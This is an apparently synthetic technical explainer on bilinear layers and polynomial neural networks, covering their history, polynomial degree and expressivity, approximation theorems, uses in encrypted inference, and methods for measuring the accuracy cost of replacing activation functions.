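# Polynomial networks and bilinear layers as replacements for activation functions

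## Activation functions and the idea of replacing them with products

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples. Nearly all networks in use can compute more than weighted sums because they apply a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, to each number in a layer separately. Polynomial networks and bilinear layers replace this function with products of learned weighted sums of the input, so each layer computes a polynomial of low degree. The degree is the largest number of input factors multiplied together in any one term, so x₁x₂ and x₁² both have degree two. Researchers have tried the idea in image recognition, language models and computation on encrypted data, for reasons that differ by field.

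### Layers and activation functions

The input to a layer is a vector x, a list of numbers such as the brightnesses of pixels or the values that stand for a word. The layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights W. Each entry of the result Wx is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with weights taken from the corresponding row of W. Many layers also add a vector of constants b, the bias, which gives Wx + b.

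A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. If one layer multiplies its input x by W and the next multiplies the result by U, the output is U(Wx) = (UW)x, and UW is itself a matrix. The same holds for any number of layers. A single linear layer cannot solve even some small problems, such as computing XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs does this, with or without an added constant.

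So something nonlinear has to stand between the matrices. The common choices are these, with z for a single entry of Wx:

- ReLU (rectified linear unit): max(0, z).
- GELU (Gaussian error linear unit): z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
- Swish: z·σ(βz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function and β is usually 1.

For z = 2, ReLU, GELU and SiLU give 2, about 1.95 and about 1.76; for z = −1, they give 0, about −0.16 and about −0.27. All three multiply z by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on z itself. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, write ReLU this way, with a gate that is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. On this view, the standard layer already contains a multiplication, and alternatives to it can differ in what they multiply by.

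### A product in place of the fixed function

The elementwise product of two vectors, written u ⊙ v, multiplies them entry by entry to give (u₁v₁, u₂v₂, …), which takes one multiplication per entry. It is also called the Hadamard product, although *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it probably appeared in Moutard's work some years before Hadamard's. The paper also reports that so many people reinvented the operation that it never acquired an agreed symbol.

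A bilinear layer computes P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), with no activation function. The matrices W and V each turn the input x into a hidden vector, the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and a third matrix P maps the result to the output. With W = V = (1 −1) and P = 1, the layer computes (x₁ − x₂)², which solves the exactly-one-of-two problem above.

A slightly larger example shows how differently the two kinds of layer behave. Let W have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), let V have rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and leave P out.

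| Input x | Wx | Vx | ReLU(Wx) | (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | (8, −2) |
| (6, 2) | (4, −2) | (8, 4) | (4, 0) | (32, −8) |
| (−3, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−4, −2) | (0, 1) | (8, −2) |

Multiplied out, the product layer's two outputs are x₁² − x₂² and 4x₂² − 2x₁x₂ for every input. The ReLU layer has no single polynomial formula, because which entries it sets to zero depends on x. Doubling the input doubles the ReLU output and quadruples the product. Flipping the sign of the input leaves the product unchanged. Adding a bias removes this symmetry, because (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) also contains terms of degree one and zero. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, treat the bias as part of the weights by appending a constant 1 to x, so the algebra stays the same.

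"Bilinear" means linear in each of two factors when the other is held fixed. Both factors, Wx and Vx, come from the same x, so the layer's output is quadratic in x. A gated linear unit (GLU) is the same layer with an activation function σ applied to one factor, as in P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)). When σ is Swish, the layer is called SwiGLU.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence on these layers comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps one vector for each. The vectors pass through alternating attention and feed-forward sublayers, and each sublayer adds its output to them.

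The feed-forward sublayer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the original design as two matrices with ReLU between them, W₂·max(0, W₁x). A bilinear layer goes here. This position matters because feed-forward sublayers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer language model (Sharkey, 2023, *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*).

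Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in the key, is a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted accordingly. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The scores are polynomials in the input because they are products of two linear maps of it, but the exponential and the division in the softmax make attention as a whole non-polynomial.

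Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale. Because the standard deviation depends on the input, dividing by it is not a polynomial operation. A fully polynomial network uses only additions and multiplications when it runs, so a network with LayerNorm can be activation-free, with no ReLU or GELU, without being fully polynomial. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) describes an activation-free feed-forward module for vision models that multiplies the outputs of two linear maps and then applies LayerNorm.

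Language models differ mainly in prediction loss. A model assigns a probability p to each token that occurs in a held-out text, and the loss is the average of −log p, so lower is better. Many papers instead report the perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 61 corresponds to a loss of about 4.11, and means that the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 61 equally likely words.

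### Why drop the activation function

One motive is to understand trained networks from their weights. Sharkey explains the obstacle by writing the hidden part of any standard layer as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is the vector of gates. With ReLU, each gate is zero or one. In general, the only way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x, which is the computation to be explained. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Vx, so the gates are linear in the input and each output is a sum over pairs of inputs with fixed coefficients. These coefficients form a tensor, an array with three indices, to which the standard tools of linear algebra apply. Sharkey was addressing a gap in an influential 2021 mathematical account of transformers by Elhage and colleagues, which covered only models without feed-forward sublayers because nobody could put those sublayers into linear form.

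People may still be unable to make sense of the coefficients, since a layer with 768 inputs has about 295,000 distinct input pairs for every output. Sharkey openly assumes that people can interpret linear maps of almost any size, and argues that if they cannot, attempts to interpret ordinary networks will fail too. That seems right, but it only makes the bilinear layer a better starting point for interpretation, and does not show that people can understand its coefficients.

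Encryption imposes a harder constraint. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. A user sends an encrypted image, the server runs its network on it, and only the user can decrypt the answer. *Activate Me!* (2025) traces the first fully homomorphic scheme to Craig Gentry's 2009 doctoral thesis, and recommends a later scheme, CKKS, for machine learning because it combines approximate arithmetic with parallel processing. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), CKKS permits additions, multiplications, rotations (which shift the entries of an encrypted vector) and rescalings (which keep the size of the numbers under control). These operations are enough to multiply a matrix by a vector, but not to compute ReLU, which depends on whether z is positive. *HE-PIM* (2026) points out that the server cannot compare encrypted values.

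The usual workaround is to keep the standard network and replace each ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it over the range of values seen in practice. A good approximation over a wide range needs a high degree, which according to *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) means more multiplications between encrypted numbers, more rescaling and longer waits. CryptoNets, a system from 2016, used the crudest substitute, squaring, which is a bilinear layer's product with W = V. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2018) reports that a CryptoNets network with four hidden layers reached 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A single prediction took 205 seconds, although batching raised the throughput to about 59,000 predictions an hour. The approach did not extend to deep networks, because the multiplication in each layer added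 noise to the encrypted messages and forced them to grow.

A network trained with products from the start has no approximation error, because the products don't stand in for another activation function. Encrypted computation still increases with depth, since each bilinear layer multiplies encrypted numbers together once. The network's softmax and LayerNorm would also have to be removed or replaced with polynomials.

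The remaining motive is the hope that products make layers more expressive, meaning able to represent more functions with the same number of weights. Wang and colleagues appeal to the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. This is limited support, because the degree may have to grow without limit, training may not find the right coefficients, and networks with ReLU have approximation theorems of their own. Writing out a general polynomial is also impractical for large inputs because, as Chrysos and colleagues note, the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the degree. They favor the elementwise product for a more practical reason, which is that it captures interactions between inputs with computation that grows only linearly with the length of the vectors. However, products can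 make training harder, as the second row of the table above shows. Multiplying large numbers produces even larger ones, and the effect compounds from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues saw unstable training in their early experiments until they added controls.

### Early history

Polynomial networks are older than most of the activation functions they would replace. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, built networks in which every unit computes a full quadratic in two inputs, with six coefficients for the constant, two linear terms, two squares and the product. The procedure fits the coefficients by least squares on one part of the data, then uses a separate part to select the units whose outputs become inputs to the next layer. Ivakhnenko called it the group method of data handling.

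The main demonstration was a model of the British economy built from 15 years of figures, 1954 to 1968. Fourteen variables give 91 pairs, so each layer fitted 91 quadratics and kept the best 14. By the sixth layer, the polynomial had degree 64 and an error of 2.71 percent. That error is suspect because there were only ten data points for fitting and three for testing, and the same three were used to select the best quadratics in every layer. The forecast for 1969 is a fairer test. For one economic index, the model predicted 0.6978, and the true value was 0.691. The simple cubic trend that the model was meant to improve on was slightly closer, at 0.6857.

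Shin and Ghosh introduced pi-sigma networks in 1991. A pi-sigma unit forms several weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together, hence pi for product and sigma for sum. Training sets the weights in the sums, so nobody has to choose in advance which inputs interact. In the form Chrysos and colleagues give, an activation function still acts on the product. A unit with two sums and no activation function computes one entry of (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

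The name "bilinear" came through language modelling, and the usual attribution to Mnih and Hinton (2007) is loose. *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* proposed a log-bilinear model, which computes a vector from the preceding words by a linear map and scores each candidate for the next word by the dot product of that vector with the candidate's own. The dot product combines the context with a candidate, whereas a bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the same input.

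Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit for convolutional language models, which multiplies two factors and applies a sigmoid to one of them. To find out how much the sigmoid contributed, they also trained a version without it, which they called bilinear and credited to Mnih and Hinton, and a purely linear version with no gate. On the Google Billion Word benchmark, a collection of shuffled English sentences, the linear network reached a perplexity of 115, far worse than the 67.6 of a classical model that counts five-word sequences. The bilinear network reached 61, and the full gated unit improved on that by about 20 points. The paper calls the improvement from the product alone surprising.

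In 2020, Shazeer used the whole family of gated linear units, including the bilinear version, in the transformer's feed-forward sublayer and added SwiGLU. SwiGLU became the widely used variant, and Pearce and colleagues describe it as prevalent in competitive models. A bilinear layer is SwiGLU without the Swish on one factor.

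## Polynomial degree: what is limited in one layer and in a whole network

A bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree two, however wide it is. Each additional layer in a stack doubles the maximum degree, so a network with a dozen layers can reach degree 4,096 and is hardly limited in degree.

### What degree counts

The degree of a term can exceed the number of inputs that interact in it, because degree counts repeated factors. For example, x₁² has degree two but involves one input, and x₁³x₂ has degree four but involves two. A term that combines k different inputs must have degree at least k, but a high degree does not mean that many inputs interact.

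The rank of a quadratic is the smallest number of squared weighted sums of the inputs that can be added or subtracted to produce it. Rank doesn't measure how many pairs of different inputs are multiplied together, since (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)² contains 4,950 such pairs and has rank one, while x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² contains none and has rank 100. The width of a bilinear layer limits the rank of its outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums u and v, and uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4, so every unit contributes at most two squares. A layer with r hidden units can therefore give each output a rank of up to 2r. Adding hidden units raises this limit but not the degree, which increases only with depth.

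### Degree in a stack of layers

When one polynomial takes another as its input, their degrees multiply. A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratics together, producing terms of degree four. A third layer reaches degree eight, and L layers reach degree 2^L, which is 4,096 for twelve layers.

Attention can raise the degree faster. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with a product of two query-key scores, as a polynomial of degree five. Each score contains the input twice, once in the query and once in the key, and the value they multiply contains it once. A block of bilinear attention and a bilinear layer therefore multiplies the degree by ten, and twelve such blocks reach degree 10¹².

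These figures are for the highest-degree term. In a plain three-layer stack without biases, every term has exactly eight input factors, so the network cannot compute x₁ or x₁x₂. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, regard this as harmful because real problems often depend on low-degree terms. They solve it with the appended constant 1 that stands in for biases. A layer can then multiply x₁ by 1 to keep a term of degree one, or 1 by 1 to make a constant, so L layers can produce every degree up to 2^L. Transformers also get low-degree terms from their residual connections, which add each sublayer's input to its output.

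A network may make little use of the degree available to it. Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In the first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the norm of the interactions. Those layers were therefore nearly linear, and the network behaved much more like a quadratic than its nominal degree of eight suggests. Accuracy also improved little beyond degree two. A linear model classified 23% of the digits correctly, a network with one bilinear layer 83.8%, and a network with four bilinear layers (degree 16) 86.5%. ReLU networks gained almost as much from the same three extra layers, so the improvement from 83.8% to 86.5% may have more to do with depth than with degree.

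### How few polynomials the weights can reach

The weights cannot independently set the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 4,096, so the degree overstates the network's flexibility. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) measure the flexibility of networks whose activation function raises each number to a fixed power r. They count the independent directions in which the resulting polynomial can move as the weights change, and call this count the dimension.

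Choraria, Dadi and colleagues warn against confusing polynomial activation functions with products across inputs in *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022). At degree two, the difference is smaller than it looks, because the identity for uv above turns any bilinear layer into a squaring layer of twice the width. Results about squaring networks therefore carry over to bilinear networks once the widths are adjusted.

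The dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c^r doesn't change the function. Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) proved in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* that the dimension equals this bound when all layers have the same width.

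A squaring network with 100 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and 100 outputs has 50,000 weights and 400 hidden units, which gives the set of functions it can represent a dimension of 49,600. Each output is a polynomial of degree 16 in 100 variables, which has about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ coefficients. The network can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the polynomials of its degree, so the degree is a poor guide to how many different functions a network can represent. This limit is not specific to squaring networks, since a ReLU network with 50,000 weights also has at most 50,000 degrees of freedom.

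Kileel and colleagues also asked which widths let a network reach essentially every polynomial of its degree (strictly, a set with the full dimension). They found that a sufficiently deep network with n inputs cannot do this if any hidden layer has 2n − 2 units or fewer, however wide the other layers are. For 768 inputs, this bottleneck is 1,534 units.

Their computations also suggested that the leanest networks that attain the full dimension always widen and then narrow, which agrees with common practice. Dao and Rodriguez (2026), in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with up to three weight matrices but disproved it in general. Their first counterexample is a squaring network with widths 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 and 1. It computes polynomials of degree 64 in two variables, which have 65 coefficients, and attains the full dimension of 65.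 Removing one unit from any hidden layer lowers the dimension to 63 or less. These results are mainly of algebraic interest, since networks of practical size are far from reaching every polynomial of their degree.

### Two approximation theorems that seem to conflict

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proves a well-known theorem about networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width and a piecewise continuous activation function. These networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial, which appears to rule polynomials out.

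A single hidden layer with a polynomial activation function cannot approximate every continuous function. If the activation function σ is a polynomial of degree k, then each hidden unit computes σ(w·x + θ), which is a polynomial in x of degree at most k. Any weighted sum of such units also has degree at most k, however many units there are. The same argument applies to a bilinear layer with k = 2, and Choraria and colleagues note that a network with a single product layer and no activation function is not a universal approximator even at infinite width. For example, the closest quadratic to ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1 is x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16, which has a maximum error of 1/16, so a bilinear layer of any width has a maximum error of at least 1/16 there.

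This is consistent with the Stone–Weierstrass theorem on approximation by polynomials, because that theorem lets the degree grow, whereas Leshno and colleagues fix the degree and let the width grow.

Depth connects the two results. Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, fixed the width and let the number of layers grow. With n inputs and m outputs, n + m + 2 units per layer are enough, and the activation function may be any polynomial that is not a straight line. Their proof resembles a program for a computer with very little memory:

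1. By Stone–Weierstrass, choose a polynomial close to the target function.
2. Reserve some units in every layer as registers that carry the inputs forward unchanged.
3. Use the remaining units to build one term at a time, with a single multiplication per step. Two squares give a product through the identity for uv.
4. Add each finished term to a register that holds the running total for the output.

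A squaring unit can pass a number x forward approximately by computing ((1 + hx)² − 1)/(2h), which equals x + hx²/2 and approaches x as h approaches 0. A bilinear layer with a constant 1 appended to its input can pass x forward exactly by computing 1·x.

The constant also has a parallel in the 1993 theorem, which Leshno and colleagues show fails without biases. For example, units that compute sin(w·x) are all odd functions, so no sum of them approximates a cosine. A bilinear stack without a constant can represent only even functions, because it ignores the sign of its input.

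Kidger and Lyons chose not to work out how the depth grows with the accuracy required, so the size of the network remains an open question. The theorems do show that a fixed low degree restricts a single layer but not a network of unlimited depth.

### A model that stays at degree two or three

Some models keep the total degree low on purpose, so that people can read them. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, introduced Scalable Polynomial Additive Models (SPAM), which have one polynomial and no stack of layers. The version of order three computes

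P(x) = b + u·x + Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)² + Σ μᵢ(wᵢ·x)³,

where training sets the constant b, the vectors u, vᵢ and wᵢ, and the coefficients λᵢ and μᵢ. The number of squares and cubes is the rank. Keeping it low is what makes the method practical. One of the test datasets, 20 Newsgroups, has 146,016 word features and therefore about 10.7 billion pairs of them, but each square needs only one vector of 146,016 numbers.

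Unlike a true polynomial, the model replaces each input by its square root in the squared terms and by its cube root in the cubed terms, keeping the sign. A product of two inputs then becomes √(xᵢxⱼ), which stops products of small numbers from becoming negligible. Doubling all the inputs also doubles every term except b, however many inputs the term combines. "Order" here therefore refers to the number of interacting factors, not the degree in the raw data.

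| Dataset and measure | SPAM, order 2 | SPAM, order 3 | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, error (lower is better) | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.501 | 0.443 |
| FICO credit data, area under the ROC curve | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| Forest cover type, accuracy | 77.3% | 80.7% | 96.9% | 88.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups, accuracy | 84.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| CUB birds, accuracy | 77.9% | 77.4% | 76.8% | 71.9% |
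| iNaturalist birds, accuracy | 46.1% | 46.8% | 45.8% | not tested |

XGBoost is a widely used method based on many decision trees. For the two bird datasets, a standard convolutional network first turns each photograph into scores for attributes such as beak shape. Only the final classifier is polynomial, so those rows are not evidence that a quadratic can recognize birds from pixels.

On the housing data, the plain polynomial with pairwise interactions has an error well above the neural network's. Dubey and colleagues' conclusion that pairwise interactions match a neural network on every dataset except forest cover therefore doesn't hold for the plain polynomial. On housing, only a variant that first passes each input through its own small neural network matches it, with an error of 0.491, and that variant is no longer a polynomial. On forest cover, the same kind of variant, with third-order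 interactions and eight learned functions per input, reached 94.1%, while learned functions with no interactions reached 75.5%. The task seems to need both interactions and flexible responses to single inputs, and a low-degree polynomial provides only the interactions.

The low order seems to help people understand the model's predictions. In an experiment with 150 participants per condition, people saw the seven most important terms behind a prediction and had to guess which of two bird species the model had chosen, so chance was 50%. They were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME, a method that explains a neural network's predictions afterwards. Longer explanations lowered the score, so the number of terms matters as well as their degree.

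### Operations that are not polynomials

Several common operations look close to polynomial, and their behavior for large inputs helps to tell them apart.

| Operation | Kind of function | Effect of doubling a large input |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layer | polynomial of degree two | output about four times as large |
| Squared ReLU, max(0, z)² | quadratic above zero, constant below | four times as large, or still zero |
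| SwiGLU | smooth, but not polynomial on any interval | about four times as large, or near zero |
| Softmax | ratio of exponentials | weights stay between 0 and 1 |
| Division by the vector's length | contains a square root and a ratio | no change |
| Division by a fixed constant | linear | twice as large |

Squared ReLU is a polynomial of degree at most two on each side of zero, but no single polynomial covers both sides. It is therefore non-polynomial under the 1993 theorem, and one wide hidden layer of such units is a universal approximator. Choraria and colleagues analyse a related layer that applies ReLU to both factors before multiplying them, and they rely on the resulting piecewise quadratic for the same reason.

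SwiGLU is not even piecewise polynomial, because Swish contains a sigmoid, so it has no polynomial degree. For small z, Swish is approximately z/2 + z²/4, so on small inputs a SwiGLU layer outputs roughly half of what a bilinear layer would, plus a cubic correction. Softmax is further from being a polynomial, since the exponential contains terms of every degree. A softmax at the end of a classifier is an exception, because it does not change which class has the highest score, and the scores can still be polynomials.

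Division alone would give a rational function, which Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, defines as a ratio of two polynomials whose denominator is always positive. Dividing by a vector's length adds a square root, so the result is neither polynomial nor rational. Dooms and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by a single average, which is constant after training, and they absorb it into the neighboring weights.

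### What polynomials do badly

The approximation theorems cover only a bounded region. Outside it, every non-constant polynomial eventually grows without limit, and a high degree makes it grow very fast. Suppose each of six layers computes 2z² − 1, which a bilinear layer with a constant input can do. If the starting value is between −1 and 1, the output stays in that range. The second row below shows the outputs for a starting value of 1.1. The third row shows the outputs from the same starting value when each layer instead computes 1 − 2·abs(z), which two ReLUs can compute and which also keeps values between −1 and 1 within that range.

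| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2z² − 1 | 1.42 | 3.03 | 17.4 | 604 | 730,000 | 1.07 × 10¹² |
| 1 − 2·abs(z) | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −7.4 |

This is the worst case because the six quadratic layers compute the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 64, which grows faster outside the interval than any other polynomial of that degree with the same bounds inside it. A trained network may grow much more slowly, but nothing in its form prevents growth this fast. Normalization that depends on the input prevents it by rescaling every vector to a standard size, but the network is then no longer fully polynomial.

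Sensitivity to small changes in the input has the same problem. In the ReLU example, the slope never exceeds 64 because each layer at most doubles it. Every ReLU network has such a bound, which follows from the norms of its weight matrices. The quadratic layers have a slope of 4,096 at z = 1, and it increases without limit as z grows. The slope of any polynomial of degree two or more is a non-constant polynomial, so it has no global bound. Any guarantee about how far a polynomial network's output can move therefore has to assume a limit on the input.

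Polynomials also approximate sharp thresholds poorly. Telgarsky points out that a polynomial needs a degree that grows like 1/ε to approximate a single ReLU to within an error ε, so making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times the degree. A rational function needs a degree that grows only like the square of ln(1/ε). ReLU networks can also approximate polynomials with few units, since the number of units needed to square a number to within ε grows like ln(1/ε).

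This matters less in a deep network, where a few layers are enough to reach a high degree. Repeating the step z → z(3 − z²)/2 moves positive numbers up to 1 toward 1 and negative numbers down to −1 toward −1. After enough repeats, the result approximates the sign of the starting value x. Multiplying it by x approximates abs(x), which in turn gives an approximation to ReLU. Each repeat takes two bilinear layers and cuts the largest error by about a third, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The method still depends on the range, because repeating the step from a starting value of 3 gives −9, then 351, and continues to diverge.

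## How to measure what a replacement costs in accuracy

Theorems about degree and approximation describe what a network could compute with the right weights, but researchers need experiments to find out how well it performs after training. They train a standard network and a second one with, for example, bilinear layers in place of the activation function. They then measure how much lower the second network's accuracy is, or how much higher its prediction loss is, with a stated quantity held equal. The result depends on which quantity they choose, so the second network can match the first when both get the same amount of data but do worse when both get the same amount of time.

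### Four quantities to hold equal

**Parameters** determine how much memory a model needs. They are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to speed. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared a transformer that reuses the same parameters at every depth with one that stores many alternative feed-forward sublayers and uses only a few of them for each token. The first looks more efficient per parameter but less efficient per operation.

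**Training data** is the number of tokens used to train each network. Matching it makes sense when text is scarce, but doesn't account for how long each network takes to process a token.

The number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the hardware, but it leaves out the time spent moving numbers in and out of memory and doesn't reflect whether operations can run in parallel.

**Clock time** is closest to what people pay for. It also depends on the chip, the software and the skill of the programmer.

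Whether a replacement loses accuracy can depend on what is held equal between the models. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compares standard transformers with versions that use gated linear units, at five sizes. At the largest size, about 2.9 billion parameters, both reached a loss of 1.49 after the same number of training steps. The gated model had slightly fewer parameters and needed 4% fewer operations, so gating did not raise the loss for a given number of steps, parameters or operations. But the gated model ran at 1.0 steps per second and the standard model at 1.3, so the standard model could complete 30% more steps in the same time.

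Researchers usually judge language models by their loss because it is less noisy than task scores, but a drop in accuracy may not show up in the loss. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, replaced the softmax in a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a sigmoid. The loss rose by only 2.4%, while average accuracy on 12 benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points. They found such mismatches mainly in changes to attention, so loss is probably a fair measure for a new feed-forward layer but a riskier one for a network without softmax.

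### Matching parameters when one layer has three matrices

A standard feed-forward sublayer has two matrices. With vectors of width 768 and a hidden size of 3,072, it has 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights. A bilinear or gated layer has three matrices, W, V and P, so at the same hidden size it would have 7,077,888 weights, or 50% more. To compare layers with the same number of weights, Shazeer cut the hidden size by a third, to 2,048, which gives 3 × 768 × 2,048 = 4,718,592.

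Shazeer's model had 24 feed-forward sublayers, so leaving the hidden size at 3,072 would have added about 57 million weights to a model of roughly 220 million. It would then have been unclear how much of any improvement came from the product and how much from the larger network.

Matching the parameter counts here also very nearly matches the number of multiplications, because each weight is used in one multiplication per token. The elementwise product adds 2,048 multiplications to the 4.7 million from the weights.

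The measured difference in accuracy also depends on which standard network is used for comparison. A matched bilinear layer differs from a ReLU layer in two ways, since it uses products and has a third fewer hidden units. It has the same matrices and hidden size as a SwiGLU layer and lacks only the Swish, so comparing it with SwiGLU isolates the effect of the activation function. That comparison is also more relevant to current language models. The two comparisons can give opposite results. In Shazeer's runs, the bilinear layer did better than ReLU and worse than SwiGLU.

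### Turning a loss gap into training data

A loss gap of 0.016 means little by itself. It is the size of the difference between Shazeer's bilinear and SwiGLU models after short training. One way to interpret it is to ask how much more data the worse network would need to catch up, which a scaling law can estimate. The usual form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022 with their Chinchilla model, is

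L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants from 240 training runs recovered from a figure in the original paper. The original fit had stopped too early because its objective was scaled incorrectly. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

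Suppose a replacement's loss is always higher than the standard network's by a gap g. To reach the loss that the standard network gets from D tokens, it needs D′ tokens, where B/D′^β = B/D^β − g. The parameter term cancels because both networks have the same size. Solving for the ratio gives

D′/D = (1 − g·D^β/B)^(−1/β).

With g = 0.016, the results are:

| Training tokens D | Data penalty B/D^β | Extra tokens needed |
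|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.458 | 10%, or 1 billion |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 26%, or 26 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 77%, or 770 billion |

The gap is 0.016 in every row, but the data penalty shrinks as training grows, so closing the gap with more data takes a larger percentage increase. By about 96 trillion tokens, the whole penalty is only 0.016, and no amount of extra data would close the gap.

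These figures are only illustrative for bilinear layers, because the constants describe standard transformers on one dataset. The loss scale also changes with the text and the tokenizer. The last row is an extrapolation, since the original runs used 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and it is sensitive to the fit, because the original constants give the same 10% at 10 billion tokens but 46% at 1 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the Chinchilla advice robust, but that advice covers how to divide a budget between parameters and data, not how much data a given loss gap is worth.

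The form of the law is also uncertain. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted this law and a version in which the parameter and data terms interact to two recent language-model designs. The interacting version had average errors of 0.13% and 0.11%, compared with 0.48% and 0.62% for the version without interaction. If the terms do interact, the extra data needed would also depend on model size.

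The most important assumption is that the gap stays constant. A replacement might instead raise B, which would make the network less efficient with data without changing the loss it approaches. If B were 3.5% higher, the gap would again be 0.016 at 10 billion tokens but only 0.003 at 1 trillion, and the extra data needed would stay near 10% throughout. Distinguishing these cases requires measurements at more than one dataset size.

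There is some evidence for a constant percentage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern transformer with one without four later improvements, including the newer activation function. The benefit of the improvements, as a multiple of training compute, hardly changed with scale. By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target loss fell. This suggests that changing the activation function has a small, steady effect. However, the transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the study did not test the activation function separately at different scales.

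### A training recipe tuned for one side

Training settings that suit one network design may not suit another. These settings include the batch size and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. This is a particular concern for products, which grow faster with their input than ReLU does, so the best learning rate for ReLU may not be the best for them.

Research on optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, shows how much tuning can distort a comparison. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made training up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many papers had used as their baseline for models of about 100 million parameters. Many new optimizers were claimed to be twice as fast as baselines of this kind, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned baseline.

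Experiments with small models need the most care, because fewer settings bring a small model close to its best loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the models came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Small models also take less compute to train, which makes a thorough search of the settings practical.

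Using the same training recipe for both sides favors whichever design the recipe was made for. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes this way, without tuning for each one. After allowing for the number of tests, they found only two changes that were clearly better than the baseline, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds. It might have trained with a different recipe. Their result is good evidence of how a change performs in an existing setup, but weaker evidence of how well it could perform with tuning.

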